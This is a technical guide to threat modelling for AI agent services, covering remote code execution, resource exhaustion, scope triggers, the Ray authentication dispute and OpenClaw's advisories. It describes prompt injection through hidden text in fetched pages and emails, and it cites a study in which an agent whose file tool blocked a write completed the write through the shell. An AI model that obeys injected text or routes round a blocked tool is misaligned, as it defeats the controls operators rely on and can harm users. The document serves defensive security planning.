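# Planning for remote code execution and resource exhaustion before an AI agent system has a runtime service

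## What changes when an agent system starts accepting requests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call, for example to download a file or run a command. Many agent projects begin as a written specification, a library or a command-line program that one person starts and stops. Some later add a runtime service, a long-running process that accepts requests and runs agents for whoever sends them. The service waits for requests at a listener, which is a network address and port or a socket on the local machine.

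Remote code execution and resource exhaustion change in importance once an agent system accepts requests. In remote code execution, an outsider makes a machine run code of the outsider's choice. In resource exhaustion, someone uses up tokens (the units of text by which providers measure and bill a model's input and output), money, memory, disk, processor time or workers until the service fails or costs too much to run. Teams that have no service yet often leave both threats out of their security planning because nothing is listening for requests. That reasoning holds for only part of the risk, and where it fails depends on what an agent does with the text it receives.

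### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. If a user asks for a summary of a document on some website, the agent first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will see. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, any earlier conversation, and the new request. The agent sends the prompt to the model, usually over the network to a provider, and parses the reply. If the reply is an ordinary answer, the turn ends. If the reply contains a tool call (here, the name of the download tool and an address), the agent runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The summary might take two rounds, but Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

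The model produces only text. The agent's code turns that text into a running command, with whatever permissions the agent's process has. Each round re-sends everything that came before, so the downloaded document stays in the prompt next to the user's instructions, and the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. According to Bolin, provider-side caching keeps most of the computation closer to linear.

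Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe the same turn as an algorithm for their own agent runtime, with two safeguards. A maximum number of rounds stops a task that would otherwise continue, and a permission check between parsing and execution allows a proposed call, denies it, or refers it to the host application for confirmation. Codex can also ask its user before it runs a shell command, but this kind of confirmation works only if someone is there to answer.

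### Terms for the two threats

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A sentence in the downloaded document addressed to AI systems reaches the model in the same prompt as the user's request. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing message, causing an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported that the agency's researchers think developers may never fully mitigate such attacks.

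The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That explanation is plausible but difficult to test. OWASP's advice, which does not depend on it, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model may do.

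Remote code execution often begins with an ordinary programming fault. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from agents, including a parser that evaluates an argument from the model as program code. But many agents run code on purpose, and a service that offers strangers a code-running tool is, strictly speaking, offering remote code execution as a feature. The risk then depends on where the code runs and what it can reach. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces the entry "Unexpected Code Execution (RCE)" from OWASP's separate list for agents. The word "unexpected" is important because it distinguishes this risk from code execution that the service intends.

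OWASP calls resource exhaustion in language-model applications "unbounded consumption." It occurs when an application permits excessive, uncontrolled use of the model, which may cause an outage, run up a ruinous bill or let someone copy the model. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this risk moved from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from something the owner does not control to something with authority. Zhang and colleagues identified the main ones in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools, and where the agent connects out over the network. Adding a listener allows strangers to send input to the first of these boundaries.

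A threat model describes what a system protects, from whom, how, and under which assumptions. Jin and colleagues published one for Agentao. The protected assets include files, credentials, saved memory and audit logs. Hostile input may come from a web page, a tool's response or another agent. They trust the host application and the operating system, treat the model as an unreliable component that others can manipulate, and place a fully compromised host out of scope. Their table of eight representative threats does not include resource exhaustion. That omission is understandable for software that one person runs on one machine, but the threat model would need to cover resource exhaustion if the system accepted other people's requests.

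A flaw already present in an agent system can go from high to critical severity when the system starts accepting requests over a network. Many publicly known flaws have a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which serves as a shared identifier, and usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The customary bands are low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The score depends partly on how an attacker gets to the flaw. Under CVSS version 3.1, a bug that gives an attacker full control with no login and no action by a user scores 8.4 if the attacker needs local access to the machine and 9.8 if the attacker can reach it across a network.

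It also helps to check who assigned a score, because the only one on record may come from the organisation that reported the flaw, which is sometimes the maker of the software. The US standards institute NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own score to every submitted CVE. After submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST stopped routinely adding a score where the submitter had already supplied one, with effect from 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026).

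### From library to network service

The agent loop can stay the same as a project grows. Agentao, for example, runs one core behind an interactive command line, an automation mode, a server mode and an interface for embedding in other programs. These differ in who can send input to the loop and whose resources it uses.

| Stage | Who can supply input directly | Whose authority the code uses | How long state lives | Who pays |
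|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or library | The developer whose program calls it | That program's, as its developer decides; a specification alone runs nothing | As long as the calling program keeps it | The owner of the calling program |
| Command-line tool | The person at the keyboard | That person's user account | One run, plus saved files and notes | That person |
| Service reachable only from its own machine | Any program on the machine that can open the connection | The account that started the service | Across many requests, until someone stops the service | The machine's owner |
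| Service on a network | Anyone who can reach the address and pass its checks | The service's account and its stored credentials | Weeks or months, for many users at once | The operator |

At every stage from the library onwards, anyone who writes what the agent reads can also supply input. An agent on a laptop with no open port will still fetch an outsider's web page. If text on that page steers the agent into running a command, the outsider has achieved remote code execution without connecting to the laptop, so the lack of a listening service does not rule out this attack.

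The argument is stronger for resource exhaustion. A person at a command line chooses the task, pays for it, notices when it hangs and can stop it with a keystroke. In a service, a stranger chooses the task and the operator pays for it, while other users wait for a free worker. A queued job may also run when nobody is available to approve its calls, so the team must decide beforehand whether a call that needs approval fails or goes through. If it goes through, the service has lost a control that the command-line version relied on.

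When a service accepts connections only from its own machine, other accounts on that machine can usually still connect to it, as can any unrelated program the user has installed. This is because an operating system does not normally reserve a local port for the person who opened it. On a computer with a single careful user, such a service is nearly private.

Some projects start to behave like services before anyone opens a port. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five widely used agents, three of them command-line tools for developers. All five have persistent memory and at least partly support scheduled or background runs. When a task starts on its own overnight and loads last week's notes, it runs unattended, as a service does.

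### What an agent adds to ordinary web-service risk

Every web service has to handle requests from strangers, and most of the methods for doing so are old. In a conventional service, developers write the operations in advance. A request to look up an order runs code written for that purpose, so they can estimate the computing resources it will use. In an agent service, the model chooses which operations to run, and how many, while the request is running. It may have access to a shell (the program that executes typed commands), the file system and stored credentials such as passwords and API keys.

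Software usually limits damage by giving each part only the privileges it needs. Zhang and colleagues found that local agents lack this protection. The components that build the prompt, parse the reply and write to memory all run with the full privileges of the user who launched the agent, with "no internal privilege boundary" to contain a fault in any of them. They contrast this with a library, where the developer who imports it decides what the finished program may do. If a team wraps its command-line agent in a web server without revisiting privileges, each of these components will still run with the full privileges of the account that launched it.

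Li and colleagues reached a similar view by looking in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven had carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections such as privilege separation and resource quotas. The paper's title therefore refers to ring 0, the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel runs without restrictions. Li and colleagues based their verdicts largely on documentation, source code and earlier papers. When they tested 25 of the less certain ones on three command-line agents, 16 held, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 changed from missing to present but weakly protected, so the count of missing mechanisms may be slightly too high, though the broad finding stands. In one experiment, an agent's file tool blocked a write, but the agent completed it through the shell, which means planners can't rely on a rule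 in one tool to bind the others.

A sandbox helps by limiting, from outside, what running code can read, change, reach and consume. It may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin explained that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the product's own shell tool. Agents can also get tools from tool servers, which are separate programs that usually connect over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

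Zhang and colleagues assembled 446 security advisories about OpenClaw's source code from the first months of 2026: 12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. Authorization bypass was the largest class, with 77 advisories. Command injection had 30 and resource exhaustion had 17. The resource exhaustion count is a poor guide to the size of the threat, because the researchers kept only cases where the fix pointed to something visible in the code, such as a missing size check, and a flood of work shows up only when a system is running. The counts also come from one heavily examined project, so they cannot supply rates for agents in general. The most common fault, failing to check who may do what, does limited harm while the owner is the only user. It does much more on an installation open to the internet, and earlier surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues found tens of thousands of these.

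Moving to a service adds risks, but it can also limit what an agent can access. A command-line agent on a developer's laptop can often access personal documents, browser sessions and the keys to several unrelated systems. An operator can run the service on a dedicated machine under an account that owns almost nothing, but has to design the system that way.

### The research agent

The later sections use the following invented example throughout. A small team maintains a research agent that takes a question, finds and reads sources, runs calculations and writes up the answer. Today it is a Python library with a command-line interface. The team plans to put it behind an HTTP service so other people can send it questions over the web.

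A request to the service will enter a job queue, and one of 50 workers will pick it up. Tasks average 4 minutes, so with every worker busy the service can finish 12.5 tasks a minute, or 750 an hour. The machine has a 500 GB disk. The agent has a download tool, which fetches files from addresses the model supplies, and a code-running tool, which executes programs the model writes. Two tool servers provide further tools, and the service will start both using launch commands it reads from a settings file. It will also save sessions to disk so that a user can return to unfinished research the next day.

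On the command line, the person who asks the question runs the resulting code under their own account and pays the model provider themselves. The team wrote its threat model for that person and put remote code execution and denial of service out of scope, on the grounds that nothing is listening for requests.

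## Record what does not apply yet and what would make it apply

The reason for the research agent's exclusion is true today, but someone reading it next year will not know whether the team thought the two threats were impossible, accepted them, or expected to revisit them.

The scope of a threat model states what the team examined and what it left out. For a system with no service, the exclusions need the most care because they can mean quite different things. "Cannot happen" means that the design rules a threat out whatever a user or an outsider does, and few exclusions are that strong. Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent instructions and tools that open-source maintainers run on their own computers, makes one such claim, that it creates email drafts and never sends them. Even this claim holds only for people who use Magpie's own mail adapters, and the project records that condition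 next to it.

"Not defended against" means that the threat applies today and the team has no control for it, so users must deal with it themselves or accept the risk.

"Not applicable until X" means that the threat needs something the system lacks, such as a listener. The team can leave the threat alone for now, but the entry becomes false when somebody adds what was missing, and nothing in its wording will show that. The entry therefore needs a scope trigger, which is a named change that obliges the team to reopen the threat model. It also needs an owner, because otherwise everyone who notices the change may assume that someone else will act. Reviewers need to check for the trigger, since a developer who adds a port rarely rereads the threat model first.

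By these definitions, the research agent's team misclassified half of its exclusion. A hostile web page can already get the agent to run code on a user's laptop, so that threat is "not defended against". Strangers can't fill all 50 workers until there is a service, so that threat is "not applicable until" the service exists.

### How published threat models word their exclusions

ModelVault's *Security threat model* covers a single-file database that runs inside another program. It lists network server exposure and isolation between customers sharing an installation under "Out of scope (for now)". "For now" implies that these exclusions are temporary, but the project doesn't specify what event would end them or who would watch for it. ModelVault handles denial of service better. It keeps the threat in scope even without a network service, because a hostile file can use up processor time,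 memory or disk when a program opens it, and it limits the sizes and counts it will accept from a file. The research agent's download tool is exposed to hostile files in the same way.

Pangolin Scale runs agents in throwaway containers. According to its *Threat model*, "There is no inbound listener", because the service checks a storage location for new jobs instead of accepting connections. But the project also points out that anyone who can write to that location can start a run. "Cannot happen" therefore applies only to connections to a port, not to jobs from strangers. A team that puts a job queue in front of its agent should limit its own exclusion in the same way.

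Apache Magpie has the most complete arrangements of the group. Its threat model, revised in November 2026, describes a system with "no listening port in its default install". The project separately lists the components that open listeners reachable only from the same machine. The threat model excludes denial of service against GitHub, mailing-list archives, CVE services and model providers, on the grounds that the framework "can amplify but not originate" such an attack. It separately accepts the risk that a flood of messages could exhaust the agent's own budget, to be re-evaluated if someone reports that the budget was exhausted or that inbound volume caused GitHub's rate limit to cut the agent off.

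That condition applies only after the damage. Magpie's rule for new security skills (sets of instructions that direct the agent) applies earlier, at review. A skill that drafts code changes does not pass without a row in the threat table. Automatic merging, which the project has not built, will need its own threat model and an outside security review if anyone proposes it. Named maintainers own the document, but Magpie's list of events that force a revision does not mention a new listener. If an existing component began accepting connections from other machines, reviewers would have to recognise this as a change in what the component trusts.

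The *Threat Model* for Bilrost, a hobby project that runs OpenClaw agents inside a virtual machine, is a good example of stating plainly which controls are missing. Its list of "Controls That Do Not Exist (Yet)" begins with rate limiting. Without it, an attacker or an agent that has gone off task could make thousands of calls to the model provider. The project rates the risk of running out of API credit at 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 3 out of 5 for impact, and marks it as a gap. A user who reads this knows to set a spending limit with the model provider. The highest score in the register, 20 out of 25, went to a Telegram chat bot that anyone who found it could use. The maintainers have since added a pairing step with a one-time code.

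Research papers exclude threats by assumption, which is harder to do in a product. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the server running the agent is secure and that the agent's programs have no flaws that allow remote code execution, so that it can focus on attacks through the agent's own interface. A product team that makes the same assumption has to secure the server and keep those flaws out of the agent's programs.

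### Changes that open a system without looking like a launch

Few teams would miss a pull request called "add public API". The changes below are smaller, and each makes some common scope assumption false.

| Change | Assumption that stops being true | Where a reviewer might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A debug web page | Nothing is listening | A new web-server dependency, or code that opens a socket |
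| A container file that publishes a port | Only this machine can connect; by default Docker publishes a port on every network interface | Container and deployment files |
| A webhook, which is an address that another service calls when something happens | The user starts every run | A new route, or a secret shared with an outside service |
| A scheduler | Someone is present to approve a tool call or stop a loop | Timer settings and automated workflows |
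| A tool server that uses HTTP | Only this agent calls these tools | The settings file that lists tool servers |
| A hosted demo | The person asking supplies the machine and pays the bill | The hosting account, often outside the repository |
| A second user | Every file and key belongs to one person | Account lists; the code may not change at all |

A test can cover some of these. Pangolin Scale offers its agents a fixed list of nine tools so that they can't grant themselves new abilities, and its automated build fails if a tool for registering abilities appears on that list. The research agent's team could write a similar test that starts the program and fails if it opens a listener. This would catch the debug page but miss the scheduler, which needs no port, and the hosted demo, which may run unchanged code on somebody's cloud account. Someone has to check for those two at each release.

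### How an assumption goes out of date

Suppose a developer on the research agent adds a page that shows running tasks and can be reached only from the same machine. A month later, a colleague writes a container file to help new contributors start quickly, and publishes the page's port so that it can be reached from outside the container. Someone then runs the container on a cloud machine for a conference demo. Each reviewer approved a small, reasonable change, but the threat model still contains the words "nothing is listening". When an outsider reports that the page lets visitors start tasks, a maintainer sees that remote code execution is out of scope and closes the report.

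Apache Magpie guards against that last step in two ways. It tags each claim with its source, and nobody may close a report because of a claim that was only inferred from the code. It also checked how the draft model would have classified about 40 past issues and fixes. Three draft exclusions would have dismissed problems that the project had fixed, including one in which a test program followed file links out of its sandbox, so the maintainers narrowed those exclusions. The check takes little work, but it can find only mistakes that resemble old bugs.

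An assumption about how people behave can fail even if the code doesn't change. Magpie relies on a maintainer reading each proposed change before approving it. The project acknowledges that a maintainer who approves everything turns the system into one that merges automatically, which its scope excludes.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework from the company Anyscale that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Users send it jobs, and a job can be any program. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported several flaws in Ray, including that it did not check who was sending the jobs. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) is labeled "Disputed" because Anyscale did not accept that the missing check was a flaw.

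Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), published two days after the CVE record, says that Ray's missing authentication is "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale reasoned that Ray is meant to run whatever code users send and that its security boundary lies outside the cluster, so operators must keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. The company also feared that users would put too much trust in a login and neglect the surrounding network. It fixed the other four reported bugs and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

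Attackers were using the open interface before the CVE was public. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first wave from September 2023 to March 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) wrote in *ShadowRay 2.0* that attackers in this wave compromised thousands of servers, used them to mine cryptocurrency, and stole secrets and data. In November 2025 they described a second campaign that spread by itself from cluster to cluster. Its operators held processor use to about 60% to avoid notice, so stolen computing time may not look like an outage.

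Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, and their figures need some care. Using the search engine Shodan, they found a few thousand Ray servers exposed to the internet at the time of their first study. They later report more than 230,000 in one passage and more than 200,000 in another. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and an exposed server is not necessarily vulnerable. The growth was still large, and it happened while Ray's documentation told people to keep clusters on a controlled network.

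Anyscale changed course that same month. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) called authentication "a missing layer" and conceded that reliance on network access was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Ray 2.52.0 let operators require a token (here, a shared secret) from every client, but the check was off by default. The security company VulnCheck issued a second CVE for that default, with a severity of 9.3. Within a week it withdrew the CVE under the CVE Program's dispute policy, partly because of the vendor's scope statement. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and also conflicted with the first CVE.

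By November 2026, Ray's development documentation described token authentication as on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Operators can still turn it off, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. Version 2.56.1, released in July 2026, predates both changes. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), updated in October 2026, still lists the original CVE as both disputed and critical, with a score of 9.8.

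### Developer or deployer

Anyscale had some good reasons for leaving security to the deployer. A developer cannot see the networks where other people install the software. Anyone the operator allows to submit jobs can already run any program, so a bug that lets them run programs gives them no new ability. The worry about false confidence was also reasonable, because Ray's tokens never expire and are sent unencrypted when the connection uses plain HTTP.

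Lumelsky and Elbaz answer that users often deploy Ray without heeding the warning. Operators who found the CVE on their systems also had no corrected version to install, because the maintainers never issued a direct fix. VulnCheck objects to the default, which the developer chooses for all users.

Each side can be right on its own point. The argument about privileges holds if the network is closed, but by March 2024 there was public evidence that many networks were not. From then on, Anyscale had reason to doubt the main assumption behind the default it kept. It makes sense for developers to answer for defaults and deployers for the network, because those are what each can change. A company in between can take on part of the work, as Red Hat does by enforcing network isolation for Ray clusters by default in its OpenShift AI platform. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* acknowledges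 the remaining gap, listing as a residual risk any difference between its documented controls and how an organisation actually deploys them. A similar disagreement has arisen over how MCP software launches local tool servers.

The research agent's team will both write the service and run it, so it has no deployer to leave the problem to.

### Is it too early to plan?

Planning for a service that does not exist can waste time. The design may change or the project may end, and a long analysis of planned components will be wrong in places by the time anyone builds them. Some teams prefer to wait until there is something to test.

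This is a good reason to keep the early work small. Magpie has not analysed automatic merging in advance, but has recorded in a few lines that any proposal for it needs an analysis. More early work is worthwhile where a later change would disturb everyone who already uses the software. According to Ray's upgrade notice, operators should distribute tokens before they install version 2.61, because from then on every machine in a cluster and every client needs the same token. Anyscale promised authentication in November 2023 and shipped it as an option two years later. Part of that delay surely came from Anyscale's view that nothing was wrong, so the case does not show how much work retrofitting takes on its own.

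The research agent's file format for saved sessions should record who owns each session from the start, because nobody can reliably work that out afterwards. The team can wait to set exact limits for each user until it has measured real tasks.

### The research agent's scope statement

The team replaces its old exclusion with the following text.

This threat model covers the research agent as a Python library and command-line program that opens no listener of its own. One person starts each run under their own account and pays the model provider. We list no threats as impossible. We do not defend against two threats: text in a web page, file or tool result may steer the agent into running code with the user's own permissions, and a large download or looping task may use up the user's disk, memory or money. Users can limit the damage by running the agent under an account that holds no valuable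 keys and setting a spending limit with the model provider. Four other threats do not apply yet. Strangers could run code on our machines once the agent takes input directly from anyone except the person who started it, whether through a listener, a webhook, a chat bot or a shared queue. Requests could fill our workers or disk, or spend our money, once we run the agent for anyone else or lend them our provider key, even for a demo. One user could read or alter another's saved session once a second person can use the same installation. A tool call that needs approval could go ahead with nobody present once any run can start on a schedule or from a queue. The release maintainer owns this list and must approve changes to server code, container files, deployment settings and tool-server settings. Every pull request includes a question about whether it makes any of these threats apply, and at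 each release the maintainer also asks about demos, shared accounts and scheduled runs. If a threat applies, the change waits until we have reopened this model and agreed release conditions, which are the tests and controls that must be in place before the service opens. The planned HTTP service makes all four threats apply, so we are reopening this model now, before anyone writes the server.

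## List the threats of a service that is still a design

The research agent's team has reopened its threat model for a server that nobody has written yet. The team knows what data the server will take in and what it will do with that data. Even without code to scan or traffic to measure, this is enough to find many of the ways an outsider could get code to run and to identify which parts of the server will need limits on the resources a request can use.

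### Draw the data flows

A threat list starts from a diagram of the planned system. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a guide for the company's own staff, shows how much detail is enough, using the example of a program that runs in a Kubernetes cluster and connects to GitLab. A diagram with one arrow between the program and GitLab would be correct, but a reader could deduce few threats from it. The more detailed diagram names each component on GitLab's side and shows how it communicates with the next, so a reader can ask whether a particular connection is encrypted or whether one cluster's program could impersonate another's.

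A table can replace the drawing. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), a draft from February, lists six data flows, each with its source, destination, data and protection. The table has a row for the agent's requests to fetch web pages but none for the pages that come back, although the document rates hidden instructions in fetched content as a high risk. Listing both directions of every exchange is safer.

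In the research agent's design, a user sends a question, a login and sometimes the identifier of a saved session to the HTTP server, which puts a job in the queue. A worker takes the job, sends prompts to the model provider and receives replies. It sends addresses to the download tool, which returns files, and programs to the code-running tool, which returns their output. It reads launch commands for the two tool servers from the settings file, exchanges calls and results with those servers, reads and writes saved sessions on disk, and returns an answer to the user.

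The team then marks the trust boundaries. The user's request and each downloaded file cross one when they enter the system. The model's reply crosses another on its way to the tools, because the model may be following text from a web page. A saved session also crosses one when the worker reads it back, because it can contain web pages fetched earlier.

Analysts can reasonably disagree about how many boundaries a system has. OpenClaw's maintainers drew five for their product, including one around the marketplace for downloadable skills, while Zhang and colleagues began with three. The count matters less than whether every flow from a less trusted place crosses a boundary.

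### Apply six threat classes at each boundary

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft whose name is made up of the initials of six classes of threat. Suppose a user asks the research agent to resume a saved session. The classes lead to these questions:

- Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. Could a caller use another person's login?
- Tampering means changing data or code. Could a caller alter a session so that the agent behaves differently when its owner returns?
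- Repudiation means denying an action. If a user denies having started an expensive job, can the operator show who did?
- Information disclosure means exposing data to someone with no right to it. Could a caller read another user's research by guessing an identifier?
- Denial of service means making the service slow or unavailable. Could somebody resume a thousand sessions at once?
- Elevation of privilege means gaining abilities without permission. Could a resumed session give its user a tool that the operator has since withdrawn?

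The team records each plausible threat with the component that should stop it and the planned control. GitLab also opens an issue for each threat, with an assignee and a due date. It advises against trying to think of everything, because a long list of obscure threats distracts from the likely and damaging ones.

OpenClaw's records also include each threat's current mitigation and remaining risk. For resource exhaustion, the February draft lists the mitigation as "None" and the remaining risk as high, because the product had no rate limiting. This is useful to anyone planning an installation. The draft also labels each threat with a technique from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Resource exhaustion and unauthorized command execution are both labelled "Erode AI Model Integrity", although neither needs to change the model. A developer would learn more from the plain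 description next to the label.

### Three questions for each boundary

STRIDE lists classes of threat, but a developer also needs to know which part of the program to inspect. When Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit, a set of rules for scanning an agent's source code, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses each boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component mediates between the two.

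The questions work just as well on a plan. For the research agent's settings file, the data is a launch command, the operation is starting a program, and the component is whatever code reads the file and starts the tool servers. Before writing any of that code, the team can see that if anyone except the maintainer can change the file, that person can run code on the server.

From their answers, Zhang and colleagues derived five more specific boundaries. The last column applies them to the research agent.

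| What crosses | What follows | Component that should check | In the research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters the prompt or saved memory | The model may treat it as an instruction | Prompt builder, memory writer | A downloaded page, or a session from last week |
| A value from the model or a user reaches something that executes it | A command, program or skill runs | Tool dispatcher, skill loader | A program for the code-running tool |
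| An action reaches files, a sandbox or memory | The agent reads, writes or allocates on the host | File-system adapter, sandbox manager | A download that could leave its folder or fill the disk |
| An address, log line or error message goes out | The agent contacts another machine or reveals data | Network client, logger | An address that the model gives to the download tool |
| A caller reaches one of the service's functions | The service acts for that caller | Permission gate at the point of entry | A request to resume a session |

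Prompt building and execution are both cases of tampering, but Zhang and colleagues kept them separate because a check on one doesn't protect the other. Even if the prompt builder removes control characters from a web page, the tool dispatcher still has to check the arguments the model produces after reading the page.

When a weakness seems to belong to two boundaries, the researchers assign it to the first one, in the order above, where the missing check should have been. For example, an attacker may control a request header that the agent writes into its log. The input comes from a user, but the fix belongs in the logger, so the weakness belongs to the outgoing boundary. A planning team can use the same rule to avoid listing one threat several times under different names.

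### What a design review can and cannot settle

ClawAudit covers four of the six STRIDE classes. Zhang and colleagues left out repudiation because it concerns the integrity of audit logs, which they weren't studying. They left out general denial of service because a scan of source code can't show how a system behaves under load.

A team planning a service has to put repudiation and denial of service back on its list of threats. Repudiation is fairly easy to plan for, since the team can decide now what the service will log and who can change the logs. Planning for denial of service takes a different kind of work from planning for code execution.

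The team can find many paths to code execution from the design diagram by tracing whether outside input can reach a component that executes it, and whether another component checks it first. The team can't predict whether a model will follow a particular hidden instruction, so it should assume that the model sometimes will and examine what happens next. Some flaws will appear only in the code, such as a program checking a file too long before using it, which gives an attacker time to swap the file.

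The drawing can also reveal some resource problems. It can show that the download tool has no size limit, but not what the limit should be. The research agent's 500 GB disk allows 10 GB for each of the 50 workers if they share it equally and nothing else uses it. That is a first estimate, and the saved sessions will reduce it. Only a load test will show how much a real task downloads and what else slows down as the disk fills. The plan should therefore record an estimated limit, the reason for it and the test whose result will replace it.

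Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a prototype agent that monitors a network and attacked it by replaying traffic. The agent's updates arrived late and its computing load rose. A design drawing could have suggested the attack, but measuring these effects required a running system.

### What the OpenClaw advisories contain

OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues could recover both the fix and scannable code for 446 of them, which fall into 84 classes of weakness. Authorization bypass is the largest class, with about 17% of the 446. Path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder it should stay in, accounts for 31, and command injection for 30.

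Attackers can also run code in ways that the command injection figure doesn't include. Path traversal can let an attacker run code by overwriting a file that the system later executes. Another ten advisories concern outside control of environment settings, and six concern an untrusted search path, which can cause a program to load the wrong file. A team that checked only the parts of its design that build shell commands would miss these threats.

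The advisories are also a good reason to write down access rules early. ClawAudit's rules detected most of the flaws in advisories published after the rules were finished, but they did worse where the mistake depended on an unwritten policy. Code that opens any session a caller names looks correct unless the reader knows that sessions have owners. A list of forbidden addresses with one missing also looks correct unless the reader knows which addresses should be on it. If the research agent's threat table states who may open a session, a later reviewer can check the code against it.

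These counts come from a single project and cover only JavaScript and TypeScript code and only flaws that somebody found and disclosed. Zhang and colleagues expect their five categories to apply to other local agents, but they have not tested this. The research agent is written in Python and will serve strangers, while OpenClaw usually works for one owner. The research agent's team can still use the classes as a list of mistakes to look for, without assuming that authorization will account for 17% of its problems.

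### Does STRIDE overlook threats to agents?

Several researchers argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh class, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. Zambare and colleagues object that STRIDE treats a system's architecture as fixed, whereas an agent plans and adapts as it runs. They prefer MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents and people it interacts with.

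Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep six classes but change their meanings. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and denial of service becomes resource exhaustion, on the grounds that running a model costs far more than checking a request. (Mauri and Damiani had used the name STRIDE-AI in 2021 for a different framework.)

The criticism is fair if the drawing shows an agent as a single box, because an analyst with a background in web services could then apply all six classes without considering that a downloaded page can act as an instruction. But Zhang and colleagues identified prompt injection under the ordinary tampering class once their drawing included the prompt builder. A more detailed drawing also helps with Zambare and colleagues' objection. Since the team can't draw the order in which the model will call its tools, it can draw every tool the model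 is able to call and assume any order.

New classes also have drawbacks. ASTRIDE's "A" combines hidden instructions with unsafe tool calls, though the two need checks in different components. In STRIDE-AI, elevation of privilege means getting a model to ignore its safety training. A team that adopted this meaning could lose the usual class for a program that escapes the code-running tool and takes over the server.

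None of the three papers tests whether its framework finds threats that a competent analyst using STRIDE would miss. Bandara and colleagues trained models to read system diagrams and list threats, using about 1,200 automatically generated examples, a sixth of them reserved for testing. They report that the models identified more threats after training on selected diagrams, but they give no accuracy figures. They also acknowledge signs of overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely.

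Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested one chatbot in a sandbox. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they added two defences. This is evidence for the defences, which a team could have chosen without the framework. They did not test resource exhaustion, and they name the single case study as a main limitation.

Zambare and colleagues tried two attacks on their own prototype. They replayed traffic to cause a denial of service and tampered with the agent's log file, and STRIDE already has a class for each attack.

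The evidence about attacks is uneven too. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and closely examined 22 that carried out attacks and released code, data or other materials. Most of these attacks reached a single agent through its prompt, memory or tools. Threats that persist or develop over a long period, which matter to a service that saves sessions for months, received less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings describe the studies they selected, so other work may fill some of the gaps.

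For now, it makes sense to keep STRIDE's six classes with their usual meanings and focus on drawing the design in more detail. Software can help with the first draft of the threat model. GitLab has an AI agent that writes threat models, but the feature's team checks each draft against how the feature works before the security team reviews it. GitLab warns its staff that smaller models produce noticeably weaker coverage.

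### Use OWASP's lists to look for gaps

OWASP's two lists are most useful after the team has made its own, because they can show what the team forgot. OWASP (2026) published the current list for language-model applications in August. Earlier rankings relied on expert judgment, and this time OWASP also tested that judgment against thousands of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order: prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for searching), and improper output handling.

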